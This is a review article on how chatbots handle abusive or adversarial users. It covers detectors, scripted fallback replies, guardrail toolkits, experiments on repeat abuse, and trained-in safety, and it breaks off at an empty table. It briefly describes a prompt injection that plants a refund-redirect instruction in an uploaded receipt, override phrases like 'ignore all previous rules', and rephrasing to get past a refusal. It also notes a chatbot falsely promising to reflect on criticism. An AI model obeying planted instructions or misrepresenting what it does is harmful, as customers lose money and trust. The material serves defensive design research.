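# Separating a chatbot's normal dialogue from a safe fallback when a conversation turns hostile

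## What the two kinds of dialogue are and how a chatbot moves between them

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, usually to do a job such as tracing a parcel, booking a table or helping with code. Some users insult chatbots, and some try to make them produce text that no operator would want to publish. Many operators therefore keep a second, restricted way of answering, and switch a conversation to it when software classifies the exchange as an attack. Developers disagree about what should generate the replies after the switch, how long the switch should last and whether to tell the user about it.

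Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot where his refund is. The chatbot looks up the order and replies that the bank needs five more working days. He writes that this is no help, then that the bot is an idiot, and his fourth message is only abuse. If the shop has no separate fallback, the model that looked up the order also answers the abuse, while still connected to the customer's records and the refund system. It might object to his tone and carry on with the refund, apologise again, or stop helping him. If the shop does have a fallback, a classifier flags the fourth message before the main model answers it. The customer then gets a message that shop staff wrote in advance, telling him that the chat can go back to his order when he is ready. The shop also needs a rule for how to handle his fifth message.

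Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested a similar situation without a fallback. They ran 48 conversations with each of eight models, giving the model a harmless task in English or Chinese and escalating the user's messages over five turns from frustration to sustained abuse. At the last turn, Grok 4.5 still did visible work on the task in 44 of its 48 replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the exchange over in 24. Claude Fable 5 never did that and always offered further help, but only 7 of its replies contained any visible work. The models had no instructions like those a shop would give its chatbot, so the exact counts may not carry over to a real service desk. The differences between models still matter, because a shop that lets its main model handle hostile customers without guidance will get that model's default behavior.

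### The terms, and three states

Operational dialogue is the chatbot's normal conversation, in which it does the work its operator deployed it for. Fallback dialogue is the set of restricted replies that take over after an attack. These may be canned replies, which somebody wrote in advance and the system sends unchanged, or they may come from a fallback model, a less capable model that answers requests the operator's safeguards kept from the main one.

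The detector is the classifier or rule that judges whether a message, a reply or a whole conversation is hostile or unsafe. When it fires, the conversation moves from operational dialogue to fallback dialogue, and that move is the redirection. The return rule decides when a redirected conversation goes back. Together these parts make a small state machine, a system that is always in exactly one of a few states and changes state only on set events:

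```
            detector fires               closing rule met
  NORMAL ---------------------> FALLBACK ----------------> ENDED
    ^                              |
    |                              |
    +------------------------------+
            return rule met
```

Every conversation starts in the normal state and stays there unless the detector detects hostility. In the fallback state, the chatbot answers each message with fallback dialogue until the return rule moves the conversation back to the normal state or a closing rule ends it. A conversation cannot leave the ended state, so a customer who still wants a refund has to open a new chat. Some designs also allow a conversation to move directly from normal to ended in grave cases, and many have no ended state.

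Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, built about the simplest working version. Their classifier checked the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either failed the check, the system sent a canned reply that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", or proposed a new subject drawn at random from a list of 1,087 safe topics. The reply then went into the conversation's history and the main model handled the next message as usual, so each fallback lasted one turn. Amazon had already put an early fallback into a commercial product. In spring 2017, according to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa’s responses*, it gave its voice assistant Alexa a "disengagement mode" that answered sexually explicit questions with one of two fixed sentences.

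The software around the model has to store the current state, because a model does not close a chat by writing that it is leaving. Guey and colleagues kept sending messages whatever the models replied, and in four conversations a model announced an unconditional end at the fourth turn. In three of those four, its reply to the fifth message did not repeat the announcement. Four conversations are very few, but they show why an operator who wants a chat to end needs a rule that closes it and cannot rely on the model's announcement.

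### Three kinds of hostility

Hostility can mean that a user abuses the bot, that a user tries to get harmful output from it, or that hostile content reaches the model through a file or web page someone else wrote. A response that suits one of these cases can be wrong for another.

The refund customer is abusing the bot itself. For *ConvAbuse* (2021), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser had gender-studies students label about 6,800 exchanges with three older chatbots. They found that 92 percent of the abuse targeted the system itself, and that sexual harassment was the largest category, at roughly 40 percent. The request behind the insults is often legitimate, so the operator needs a way to deal with the tone without dropping the task. In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser set aside the well-being of the systems and argued that designers should discourage abuse because habits people form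 with machines can carry over to other people.

Frustration seems to feed this sort of abuse. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines 777,453 English conversations from a public collection in which people tried out and compared 25 models in 2023. Messages that matched a list of insults, threats and profanities rose from 0.84 percent of first turns to 1.25 percent of twelfth turns, including false matches. A hostile message followed 3.16 percent of the replies that contained an apology and 1.66 percent of the rest. Hard conversations may lead to both apologies and anger, and the paper makes no causal claim, but these figures are no evidence that another apology will calm the refund customer down.

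Users who try to draw out harmful output aren't always rude. They may order the model to disregard its rules, claim an authority they don't have, or politely ask for a racist joke. The operator has to withhold the output whatever the tone, which is a reason to check the model's draft as well as the user's message. The timing differs too. In Zeng and colleagues' data, coercive messages were most common at the first turn, at 1.14 percent, and fell to 0.53 percent at the second, which fits users pasting in an override they prepared beforehand.

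The best-known example of this kind of failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and shut down the same month because it produced offensive language. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) names a class of failures after Tay and cites it as a warning about users who try to provoke unsafe replies. Designers still cite Tay to explain why a chatbot needs a plan for hostile users.

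A single filter cannot cover both toxic content and abuse or coercion of the assistant. Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors over the same 1.5 million user turns: a list of patterns for abuse and coercion, and OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores text for toxic content. Agreement between the pattern list and the classifier's harassment and hate labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among sampled messages that only the moderation classifier had flagged for harassment or hate, 8.1 percent attacked the assistant, and most of the others asked it to write something toxic. A toxicity filter would also miss an instruction to ignore all previous rules, because it contains no toxic words.

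Prompt injection is different again. It uses instructions hidden in content that a model reads but the user did not write, such as a web page or file. Suppose the refund customer uploads a courier's receipt in which someone has planted a line telling the chatbot to send the refund to another account. The customer has typed nothing hostile and may well be the victim, so moving him to fallback dialogue would cut off the wrong person. The system should instead discard the file or treat it as text that must never trigger an action, and the customer should probably be told. A detector that checks only what users type will miss the planted line.

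### How common hostility is

The most commonly cited figure is that 5 to 30 percent of user utterances are abusive. Dinan and colleagues and Cercas Curry and colleagues both repeat it. It predates today's language models, and the numbers behind it don't all measure the same thing. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) searched 600,000 conversations with American customers for keywords and found abuse in about 5 percent of the corpus, most of it sexually explicit. It took the figures of 11 percent and 30 percent from earlier work by others. The *#MeToo* paper by Cercas Curry and Rieser, which the later authors credit for the range, found sexually explicit messages in about 4 percent of 360,000 conversations.

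The claim that about one conversation in ten is abusive also comes from the 11 percent figure. Times Higher Education reported in 2006 that researcher Antonella De Angeli had found 11 percent of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky to be pornographic. She separately found that 10 percent of the words were offensive, but neither figure measures the rate of attacks per conversation.

The closest historical figure for how often users abuse a chatbot built for a specific task comes from *ConvAbuse*. One of its three systems, CarbonBot, tried to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to buy carbon offsets for their flights. Annotators labelled everything its users wrote between October 2019 and December 2020, and 6.7 percent of their labels indicated abuse, on a scale that counted even merely impolite remarks. The figure was above 20 percent for the other two chatbots, but for those the researchers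 had selected conversations that contained suspicious words.

No deployment-wide figure from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The newest large measurement, by Zeng and colleagues, uses conversations from April to August 2023. They found that 4.96 percent of user turns triggered at least one of their two detectors. After they narrowed the flags to exclude general sexual and violent content and corrected for false alarms, they estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90 percent of turns. That estimate omits mistreatment that both detectors missed, and a check of 29 unflagged messages found 4 such cases. People testing models against each other also behave differently from people seeking a refund.

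An operator cannot safely assume that its chatbot will have the same harassment rate as someone else's, either. The share of conversations with harassing messages ranged from 0.54 percent for one model to 7.21 percent for another. Most of that gap was already present in the first message, before the model had replied, so it is explained more by who uses each model than by how the model behaves.

### Where designs differ

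The remaining views in the debate differ on five choices: what input the detector uses, how easily it triggers, what responds in place of the normal dialogue, what the user is told, and when normal dialogue resumes.

A detector can check the latest message alone, the model's draft reply, the whole conversation, or the files and pages the model reads. Checking one message at a time takes little compute but works poorly for insults, because they build up over a session and their meaning can depend on earlier messages. The annotators for *ConvAbuse* saw the preceding turns for that reason.

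A more sensitive detector produces more false positives (harmless messages or conversations that it flags) and fewer false negatives (attacks that it misses). Keyword lists produce many of both, because people swear out of frustration or for emphasis, and subtle abuse often contains no swear word. Zeng and colleagues had another model re-read a sample of the turns their profanity patterns had caught, and only 11.5 percent contained profanity directed at the assistant. A shop that redirects every customer who swears will therefore mostly redirect people who were not attacking anything. The patterns for override attempts were more accurate, with 82.4 percent of the sampled turns confirmed.

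When hostile messages are rare, even a good detector can flag more harmless messages than hostile ones. Suppose that 900 of every 100,000 messages are hostile, close to the corrected rate above, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It will catch 810 hostile messages and flag 991 harmless ones, so more than half of all redirections will go to customers who did nothing wrong. A stricter threshold would flag fewer harmless messages but miss more hostile ones. The social chatbot in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) eased this tradeoff by varying its response. It apologized when a remark was more critical than offensive, and tried to steer the user elsewhere only when a remark was offensive.

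As for what answers instead, the candidates are a fixed script, the same model, a less capable model, or nothing, because the chat ends.

A few words can change how much the user learns from a fallback reply. The canned reply that Xu and colleagues used sounds as if the bot doesn't know what to say, and nobody could tell from it that a classifier had triggered it. One of Alexa's two sentences, "I'm not going to respond to that", makes the refusal plain but gives no reason. An operator could also tell the user that the chat is now in a restricted mode and explain how to leave it.

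The chatbot can return to normal dialogue at the next message, after several harmless messages, after a staff member has looked at the chat, or never. The right wait probably depends on the kind of hostility that triggered the fallback. Someone who opened with a prepared override may well try another as soon as the main model is back. The refund customer is angry because he still has no refund, and keeping him in fallback dialogue for the rest of the chat leaves that problem unresolved.

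## The case for a fixed script on a separate path

A canned reply is the easiest fallback to check, because staff can read every word before a customer does. A lawyer can approve it, and a translator can prepare it in each language the shop's customers speak. The text is the same every time it is triggered, whereas a language model writes a new reply each time, so testers see only a sample of what it might write.

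An attacker cannot change the wording of a fixed script. Getting a racist joke from a chatbot requires a message that alters what the model writes, but no model writes the replies on the scripted path, so repeated attempts all get the same sentence. The script also needs no connection to customer records or the refund system, so nobody can use it to send money.

The tests by Guey and colleagues illustrate the variation that a script removes. At the last turn of their 48 escalating conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model ended the exchange unconditionally in 15, stepped back in a less final way in 11 and did neither in the other 22. Some variation is unsurprising because the conversations differed in language and task, but an operator relying on that model could not have told its staff beforehand which response an abusive customer would get.

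These advantages apply only when the detector fires. An attacker who cannot alter the canned reply may still find a message that the detector misses, and the main model will then answer it. How much a script protects the operator therefore depends heavily on the detector.

### The two-stage design

Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research measured that dependence. They started with a chatbot that had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They called the guarded version a two-stage model because it sends a canned reply or changes the subject whenever the classifier rejects the user's message or the chatbot's draft. These scripted replies stay in the conversation history, so the chatbot may answer sensibly when a user comments on one.

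The sentence that changes the subject is fixed except for the topic, which the system fills in with one of its 1,087 safe topics. A reviewer could read every version in advance, but not check how a topic will fit the message before it. In one test conversation, a user wrote that they made fun of old people, who were gross. Without the classifier, the chatbot agreed that old people are gross. With it, the system asked whether the user would like to talk about the musician Gary Numan, which is an odd question but not one an operator would have to apologize for.

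Much of the work went into the detector. Earlier classifiers, trained on isolated comments, performed poorly when a user coaxed a chatbot into offensive replies over several turns. The researchers paid crowdworkers to coax a range of chatbots in this way and collected 5,784 conversations. Annotators marked about 40 percent of the messages as offensive, and the chatbots had written a third of those. A classifier trained on these conversations could take earlier messages into account when judging a new one.

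Raters read excerpts from 180 hostile conversations kept out of the training data and judged the safety of each system's replies. They accepted 55.0 percent of the replies from the chatbot alone. Adding an older classifier raised that to 78.2 percent, a newer one trained on existing data to 87.2 percent, and one also trained on the crowdworkers' attacks to 94.4 percent. All three versions with a classifier used the same random changes of subject, so the rise from 78.2 to 94.4 percent came from better detection. The 94.4 percent version also scored higher than chatbots trained to give the safe replies without a classifier.

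The safeguard seemed to do little harm to ordinary conversation. When crowdworkers compared pairs of friendly chats and chose the partner they would rather talk to at length, 47 percent picked the guarded chatbot and 53 percent the plain one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The guarded chatbot changed the subject in 0.3 percent of its replies to people who were chatting normally. Adding a filter for topics such as politics and medical advice raised the safety score to 96.6 percent, but it also raised the rate of subject changes in normal chats to 4.8 percent of replies.

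Users may not like the two kinds of scripted reply equally. Xu and colleagues compared them only in chatbots trained to generate the replies themselves. Forty percent of raters preferred the version with the noncommittal "not sure what to say" reply to the plain chatbot, and 46 percent preferred the version that changed the subject. Only the noncommittal version did significantly worse than the plain chatbot. Changing the subject may work better because even a strange suggestion gives the user something to answer.

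The 94.4 percent figure is for single replies to fixed excerpts, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If 5.6 percent of replies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in ten hostile messages is about 44 percent. Real failures are unlikely to be independent. The crowdworkers got more unsafe replies late in a conversation than early on, which the researchers attributed to people learning that particular chatbot's weaknesses.

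Their failure cases also show what such a detector misses. In one, a user asked whether the chatbot would kill someone if nobody could see. The message contained no insult or swear word, and the classifier didn't flag it. The chatbot answered that it didn't know if it could. The script isn't at fault in cases like this, because the system never sent it.

### Flows with predefined replies

Developers can now build such a path with existing tools. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that Nvidia released in 2023, lets a developer describe parts of a conversation as flows. A flow for the refund customer might look like this:

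```
define user insult assistant
  "you are an idiot"
  "what a useless bot"

define bot offer to resume refund
  "I won't respond to insults. Your refund request is
   still open, and we can go back to it at any time."

define flow hostile customer
  user insult assistant
  bot offer to resume refund
```

The first block gives examples of an intent, which is a label for what a user is trying to do. When a message arrives, the toolkit looks for similar examples and has a language model choose the intent that fits best. If the model chooses "insult assistant", the flow at the bottom determines the reply, which the toolkit sends exactly as the developer wrote it.

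The customer's insult does not have to match an example word for word, which makes the flow more flexible than a keyword list, but a language model now helps choose the path. An attacker might disguise a message so that the model assigns it a harmless intent, although that would not change the wording of the scripted reply. Developers can also lose the fixed wording by accident, because if a flow names a reply that nobody has written, the toolkit has a language model write it.

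Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots, divides the work differently in its CALM system (Conversational AI with Language Models). A language model translates the conversation into commands from a limited set, such as starting a refund or recording an order number. Ordinary software then carries out the commands and picks the replies, which are normally templates the developer wrote. Much of the operational dialogue is therefore scripted too, so an attacker has less to gain from staying in it.

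CALM also keeps track of a process when another interrupts it. After replying to an insult, the chatbot can return to the refund at the step where the customer left it, so the developer doesn't have to build a basic rule for returning. An optional component uses a language model to rephrase the templates to suit the conversation. This may make the fallback less stilted, but with it on, the operator can't review the exact words before the customer sees them.

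Neither tool removes the problem Xu and colleagues ran into. Staff can write a reply in advance, but software still has to recognize when to send it.

### Whether a script calms an abusive user

A script can keep a chatbot from responding badly without making the customer any less angry. The best evidence on this comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon let university teams test social chatbots on its customers. People in the United States who said "let's chat" to their Alexa device got one of the competing chatbots at random.

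*Neural Generation Meets Real People* compares eight scripted responses to offensive remarks, tested in a chatbot that a Stanford team entered in a competition. The chatbot detected these remarks using a list of offensive phrases. Depending on the script, it then declined to discuss the remark, asked why the user had made it, objected to it, or expressed sympathy with the user's wish to talk about it. Some versions added the user's name, and some went straight to a new topic, for instance by asking who the user's favorite musician was. The team measured the re-offense rate, the share of users who made another offensive remark in the same conversation.

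Members of the group then ran a larger trial. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) covers 13,276 conversations with offensive language, collected between May and August 2020. In each conversation, the chatbot picked one of the same eight strategies and used it throughout.

| Scripted response | Re-offense rate, first trial | Re-offense rate, larger trial | Conversations, larger trial |
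|---|---|---|---|
| Decline ("I'd rather not talk about that") | 0.554 ± 0.049 | 0.918 ± 0.007 | 1,724 |
| Decline, with name | 0.391 ± 0.061 | 0.938 ± 0.008 | 867 |
| Decline, new topic | 0.583 ± 0.047 | 0.466 ± 0.012 | 1,759 |
| Decline, with name, new topic | 0.346 ± 0.066 | 0.406 ± 0.017 | 860 |
| Ask why ("Why did you say that?") | 0.520 ± 0.049 | 0.952 ± 0.005 | 1,755 |
| Ask why, with name | 0.638 ± 0.070 | 0.947 ± 0.008 | 836 |
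| Object to the remark, new topic | 0.567 ± 0.042 | 0.471 ± 0.012 | 1,859 |
| Sympathize, new topic | 0.461 ± 0.046 | 0.432 ± 0.012 | 1,814 |

Both papers label their ± figures as confidence intervals, but in the larger trial each figure is one standard error, so 95 percent intervals would be about twice as wide. Even with those wider intervals, the gap between responses with and without a new topic is far too large to be chance.

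Declining, using the person's name and moving to a new topic had the lowest re-offense rate in both trials, at 0.346 and 0.406. The trials point to different reasons why it worked. In the first, the name seemed to lower the rate, since adding a name to a bare refusal cut it from 0.554 to 0.391 and adding a new topic did not cut it. In the larger trial, adding a name to a bare refusal had no benefit, while a new topic roughly halved the rate. The name helped there only in combination with a new topic, by 6 percentage points.

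The larger trial deserves more weight because its estimates are much more precise, but its results on names are harder to interpret. The chatbot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and people who introduce themselves to a chatbot may be more cooperative than people who don't. However, the rate was not lower when the chatbot used the name without offering a new topic, which suggests that this difference alone doesn't explain the benefit.

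The new topic also delayed further abuse. When users who heard only a refusal offended again, they nearly always did so on the next turn. With a name and a new topic, those who offended again took 8.6 turns on average, and those who didn't went on talking for about 16 turns. The re-offense rate was lower even though longer conversations leave more room for another offensive remark. This may be partly because a voice assistant that declines and then goes quiet leaves the user to find something to say, and repeating the insult is easy.

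Asking people to explain themselves did badly. Li and colleagues had expected the question to make users reflect, but most repeated the remark. In the first trial, asking why and adding the user's name produced the highest rate, 0.638. The Stanford team suspected that hearing their own name prompted people to defend what they had said.

In the larger trial, objecting to a remark before changing the topic made no measurable difference, with a rate of 0.471 against 0.466 for a polite refusal. This matters because more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual and Alexa has a female voice by default. Li and colleagues warned that moving on smoothly could let users believe such remarks also go unnoticed in real life. An operator who shares this concern can include an objection in the script, apparently without provoking more abuse.

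The exact rates are not a reliable guide to how another chatbot would perform. A plain refusal had a re-offense rate of 0.554 in one trial and 0.918 in the other, although the chatbots came from the same group and used nearly the same words. That difference is bigger than the one between the best and worst responses in the first trial. The reason isn't clear. In the larger trial, the filter used to count repeat offenses was deliberately broad, and about one in six of the remarks it flagged was not overtly offensive. That would have raised all the rates in that trial somewhat, but it could hardly explain so large a gap.

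A social chatbot can move on to any topic, but the refund customer came about his money, and a question about his favorite musician would probably make him angrier. The closest equivalent for a shop is a script that refuses the insult and goes back to the order, as in the flow above. Neither trial tested such a script or measured whether people got what they came for.

### Why onlookers and participants prefer other replies

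Before the Stanford trials, Cercas Curry and Rieser asked people outside the conversation how a chatbot should respond to sexual harassment. They collected 2,441 replies that commercial assistants, older rule-based chatbots and other systems had given to such harassment, and had 472 crowdworkers rate whether each reply would be acceptable behavior at work. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

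Polite refusal had the highest average rating at 0.480, followed by giving no answer at 0.445. Deliberately changing the subject came sixth at 0.414, and insulting the user back came last at 0.341. These averages were close together, and ratings varied far more within each category. The commercial assistants seldom refused politely. Alexa did so 2 percent of the time and Microsoft's Cortana 17 percent.

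Raters' preferences depended on what the user had just said. After sexual demands, they preferred replies that avoided a direct answer, which ranked only ninth overall. Telling the user off did comparatively well after sexualized insults. Raters aged 45 and over scored jokes lower, at an average of 0.308, than every younger group, all of which averaged more than 0.42. A single canned reply for all hostile messages would ignore these differences, but an operator could write several and use the detector to choose among them.

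*Empathy Is All You Need* (Chin, Molefi and Yi, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment whose results favoured an empathetic response to abuse. The researchers tested three styles of response (avoidance, empathy and counterattack) against three kinds of abuse (insults, threats and swearing). Each participant used one kind of abuse with a chatbot of each style in turn and reported their feelings after each session. The researchers looked for guilt and shame because earlier work had linked them to less aggression. People felt less anger and more guilt after talking to the empathetic chatbot, and judged it the most capable. They rated the avoiding chatbot the least appropriate.

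The Stanford data give weaker support for sympathy, and any benefit it has is much smaller than that of offering a new topic. Among responses that offered a new topic, the sympathetic one had a re-offense rate 3.5 percentage points lower than the plain refusal. Li and colleagues cautioned that this difference was significant only before they corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rankings differ because the studies asked different people about different things. Onlookers judge whether a reply is proper, and most people would expect a firm, courteous refusal from an employee. The person who sent the insult may send another anyway. The Stanford script closest to the onlookers' favorite was "I'd rather not talk about that", and in the larger trial 92 percent of the people who heard it offended again. Changing the subject, which onlookers ranked sixth, was the element that reduced abuse most.

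Reported feelings also don't reliably predict behavior, since someone can feel guilty and carry on, or stop out of boredom. The participants were abusing a chatbot because the experiment required it. Cercas Curry and Rieser had raised that objection to an earlier version of the experiment, and argued that the final test should be with people who turn abusive without being asked to.

Re-offense is also an incomplete measure, because a person who gives up and leaves cannot offend again. A reply that drove every angry customer away would get a perfect score. A shop should therefore track whether customers finish their business after the script appears, alongside any count of repeated insults. Onlookers' ratings are still useful for judging the script's tone, because screenshots of a chatbot's replies can reach many people who never insulted it.

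All of these experiments are from 2020 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with users of a current assistant. Guey and colleagues tested current models, but they wrote every user message in advance, so their study couldn't show whether a reply calms people down. They found that models differ in whether they address hostility. Claude Fable 5 responded to the user's tone or treatment in 47 of its 48 final replies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none. A canned sentence may also seem more abrupt today than in 2020 because the replies before it are more fluent, but it is unclear whether that makes people angrier.

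### Where a script fails

A script cannot respond to what its writers did not foresee. The Stanford team found this even with ordinary misunderstandings. When nothing else applied, its chatbot said "Sorry, I'm not sure how to answer that". The team concluded that this left users feeling ignored, and built a model to write a more fitting reply. Xu and colleagues' canned reply has similar wording, and a customer who has just complained about a missing refund would probably take it badly.

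Writers can narrow the gap by preparing different scripts for different situations. The Stanford team sorted offensive remarks into six types, including sexual remarks, insults and criticism, and wrote matching text for the replies that objected or sympathized. To do so, it labeled by hand the 500 most common remarks, which made up 53 percent of all the offensive remarks it had collected by then. The rest were too varied for the list to cover completely, and each new script adds text to review and translate.

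A fixed script can still produce unintended wording if its template has blanks for user input. The best response in both Stanford trials included the user's name, the only part the user supplies. Someone who gives an insult as a name could make the chatbot repeat it. A shop can avoid this by taking the name from the customer's account or checking it before the script uses it.

The most serious failure is a script that treats a person in distress as an attacker. Desperate people may swear, threaten or say that they hate everyone, and a classifier with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" cannot distinguish them from bullies. Xu and colleagues give a training example in which a user says they hate everyone. The classifier marked the exchange as unsafe, and the prescribed reply proposed talking about Party City, a chain of party supply shops. That reply would be harmless if the user were joking,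 but a user who meant it would have reason to think that nobody was listening, and might not try again. The researchers acknowledged that their work did not focus on replies to people who express an intention to harm themselves.

The Stanford group later gave such users a separate path. Its 2022 paper on the chatbot's next version, also titled *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, describes a response to abuse that follows Li and colleagues in combining a calming statement, the user's name and a new topic. When a user mentions a personal struggle, a separate component asks questions such as when the feeling started and acknowledges that the situation sounds difficult. Developers wrote the opening of some of these replies, and a language model completed them. The team did not trust a model to manage the whole conversation because they expected its replies to deteriorate quickly.

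A detector needs at least one label besides safe and unsafe. When it is unsure whether a user is abusive or in distress, treating them as distressed is usually the less harmful mistake, because a kind message does not harm an abusive user. Fixed text can be an advantage here. If the reply includes a crisis line number, staff can check it for each country the chatbot serves, whereas a model that writes a new message each time might get it wrong.

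## The case for one model that answers hostile users itself

A hostile message often contains something worth answering. Suppose that in one message the refund customer calls the bot an idiot, gives the order number it had asked for and demands the manager's home address. A script would respond to the insult and ignore the order number. A model that reads the whole conversation can look up the order, refuse to give out the address and ignore the insult, all without changing its tone.

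A single model also has no separate fallback dialogue, so an attacker cannot force a conversation into it and a harmless message containing a swear word cannot trigger it by mistake. The shop needs no rule for returning customers to the normal conversation because they never leave it.

All of this assumes that the model handles hostility well, but the models Guey and colleagues tested varied a great deal. Developers therefore have to train the behavior they want, and they have tried several ways to do so.

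### Training the safe reply into the model

Xu and colleagues built a two-stage chatbot with a classifier outside the model, but they also tried to make a chatbot safe without one. They thought safety should eventually be part of the model itself. They also noted that a separate classifier needs extra computing power, and that anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can remove its classifier.

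If offensive conversations are deleted from the training data, the chatbot doesn't learn how to respond to abuse, and chatbots of that period often copied the user's words. The researchers' alternative, which they called "baked-in" safety, keeps the offensive message and changes the reply. A classifier checks the training conversations, and wherever it flags the last message or the reply to it, a canned reply replaces the original one. In one example, someone remarks that a man is ugly, and the altered version replaces the reply "So are you!" with a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding. The chatbot then trains on the altered conversations in the usual way, and no classifier runs once the chatbot is in use.

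The researchers also had to decide how much weight to give the altered examples. At the lowest weight they tried, their 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot changed the subject in 0.2 percent of its replies to messages from Reddit, and an automatic toxicity classifier flagged 7.5 percent of its replies. At the highest weight, it changed the subject in 66.1 percent and the classifier flagged 0.9 percent. In ordinary conversations between crowdworkers, it changed the subject in only 0.2 percent of replies even at the highest weight. The weight works much like a detector's threshold, except that an operator has to retrain the model to adjust it.

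The fairest comparison with the two-stage design uses the same classifier once to alter the training data and once as an outside check. Xu and colleagues did this with two classifiers, the second of which had extra training on conversations that software had labeled.

| Chatbot | Replies judged safe in hostile conversations | Raters who preferred it to the plain chatbot | Subject changes in friendly chats |
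|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | n/a | n/a |
| First classifier, outside | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| First classifier, baked in | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Second classifier, outside | 83.9% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Second classifier, baked in | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |

The outside check was safer with both classifiers. The gap of 11.6 percentage points with the first is probably too large to be chance. The gap with the second is 5.6 points, which could easily be chance with only 180 test conversations. One likely reason the outside check was safer is that a classifier can read the finished draft and reject it, whereas the baked-in chatbot has to get the reply right as it writes.

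None of the differences in raters' preferences was statistically significant, so baking safety in did not make the chatbot noticeably duller. Baking it in also avoided needless interruptions in friendly chats with the first classifier, but this advantage disappeared with the second. The researchers did not bake in their best classifier, which reached 94.4 percent as an outside check, so nobody knows how much of the gap it would have closed.

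These results are from 2020 and test only part of the case for a single model, because the baked-in chatbot's safe replies were still canned changes of subject. Although it had no separate fallback to switch to, it couldn't refuse to give the address and still look up the order.

### Repairing a reply without changing the subject

Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, objected to changing the subject at all, because it breaks the flow of the conversation. They proposed removing the words that had triggered the toxic reply from the model's input and having the same model write its reply again.

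Their method starts when a toxicity detector flags the model's draft. Software first finds the word in the draft that did most to set off the detector. It then finds the word in the user's message that did most to produce that word, hides the user's word from the model and has the model write a new reply. If the detector flags the new draft too, the process repeats with more words hidden. The model might then answer the refund customer's question as if he had left out the insult.

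The researchers tested this on a small chatbot in 100 simulated conversations. At the third turn, an automated attacker sent a message designed to sound natural but draw out a toxic reply. Human raters judged that this worked about 20 percent of the time. Both the repair method and a change of subject eliminated every reply that the detector flagged as toxic, and hiding a single word was usually enough. Raters also compared 27 conversations for each defense, scoring the repaired replies highest for fluency and relevance to the conversation and rating the changes of subject poorly for relevance.

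The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the method kept making repairs until the output passed that same detector. In a second, more informative test, the researchers gave GPT-2, an older text model, 100,000 passages, many of which tend to lead to toxic continuations. One round of repair cut toxic results by 81 percent when measured by the method's built-in detector, but by only 31 and 23 percent when measured by two others.

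Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledged that the method may fail when no particular word makes a sentence toxic. Hiding words can also remove information the model needs. If the customer writes that he will burn the warehouse down and the method hides "burn", the model may miss the threat and continue with his refund. The method lets one model write all the replies, but it still depends on an outside detector.

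### When the user is right to object

Sometimes a user turns hostile because of something the chatbot said. If a detector classified the complaint as an attack, the system would penalize the user for the chatbot's mistake, and changing the subject would look evasive.

In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) trained chatbots for this situation. They took conversations that ended in an offensive message and asked crowdworkers to object to it. Other crowdworkers then wrote replies that accepted the criticism politely. The researchers mixed the resulting 7,881 conversations with ordinary chat to retrain the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot from Xu's experiments.

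Before retraining, the chatbot apologized in 19.2 percent of its replies to such objections and often defended what it had said. Afterwards, it apologized in about 90 percent. The researchers also tested the original chatbot with Xu's outside classifier, and this combination ignored the criticism more often than any other system in the comparison. Raters chose the retrained chatbot over the one with the classifier 81 percent of the time when asked which reply would lead to a more civil conversation.

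In normal conversation, the retrained chatbot said "sorry" in only 6.1 percent of its replies, up from 4.7 percent, mostly to express sympathy. But it was easy to confuse. When a user learned that American women could not vote until 1920 and called that sexist, the chatbot apologized as if the user had accused it. A small change in wording could also trigger an apology. The chatbot responded sensibly to "That's an awful thing that she said to you!" but apologized in response to "That's an awful thing to say to another person!"

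So a single model can still have something like a switch inside it that users can trigger by accident or on purpose. Five sentences accounted for 85 percent of the chatbot's responses to criticism, which is close to a set of canned replies. Some of these responses also made false promises, which a shop should avoid. The chatbot often promised to reflect on the criticism, but the system didn't learn from it, and Ung and colleagues noted that the chatbot would go on making the same mistake.

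### Rewarding safe help instead of refusals

Language models and the methods for training them have improved greatly since these experiments. For several years, the standard approach to harmful requests was refusal training, which teaches a model to either answer a request fully or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

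The researchers illustrated the problem with a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had refusal training, answered in full when the question sounded like an engineering exercise. When they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, it refused in one sentence. An attacker could therefore get the answer by rephrasing, while an honest user who worded the question badly would be refused.

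Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a polite refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then writes many replies, and a scoring system rewards each one according to the formula

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can earn its helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or, when that would be unsafe, by offering something else useful. The following invented scores show how the formula works for the fireworks question.

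| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
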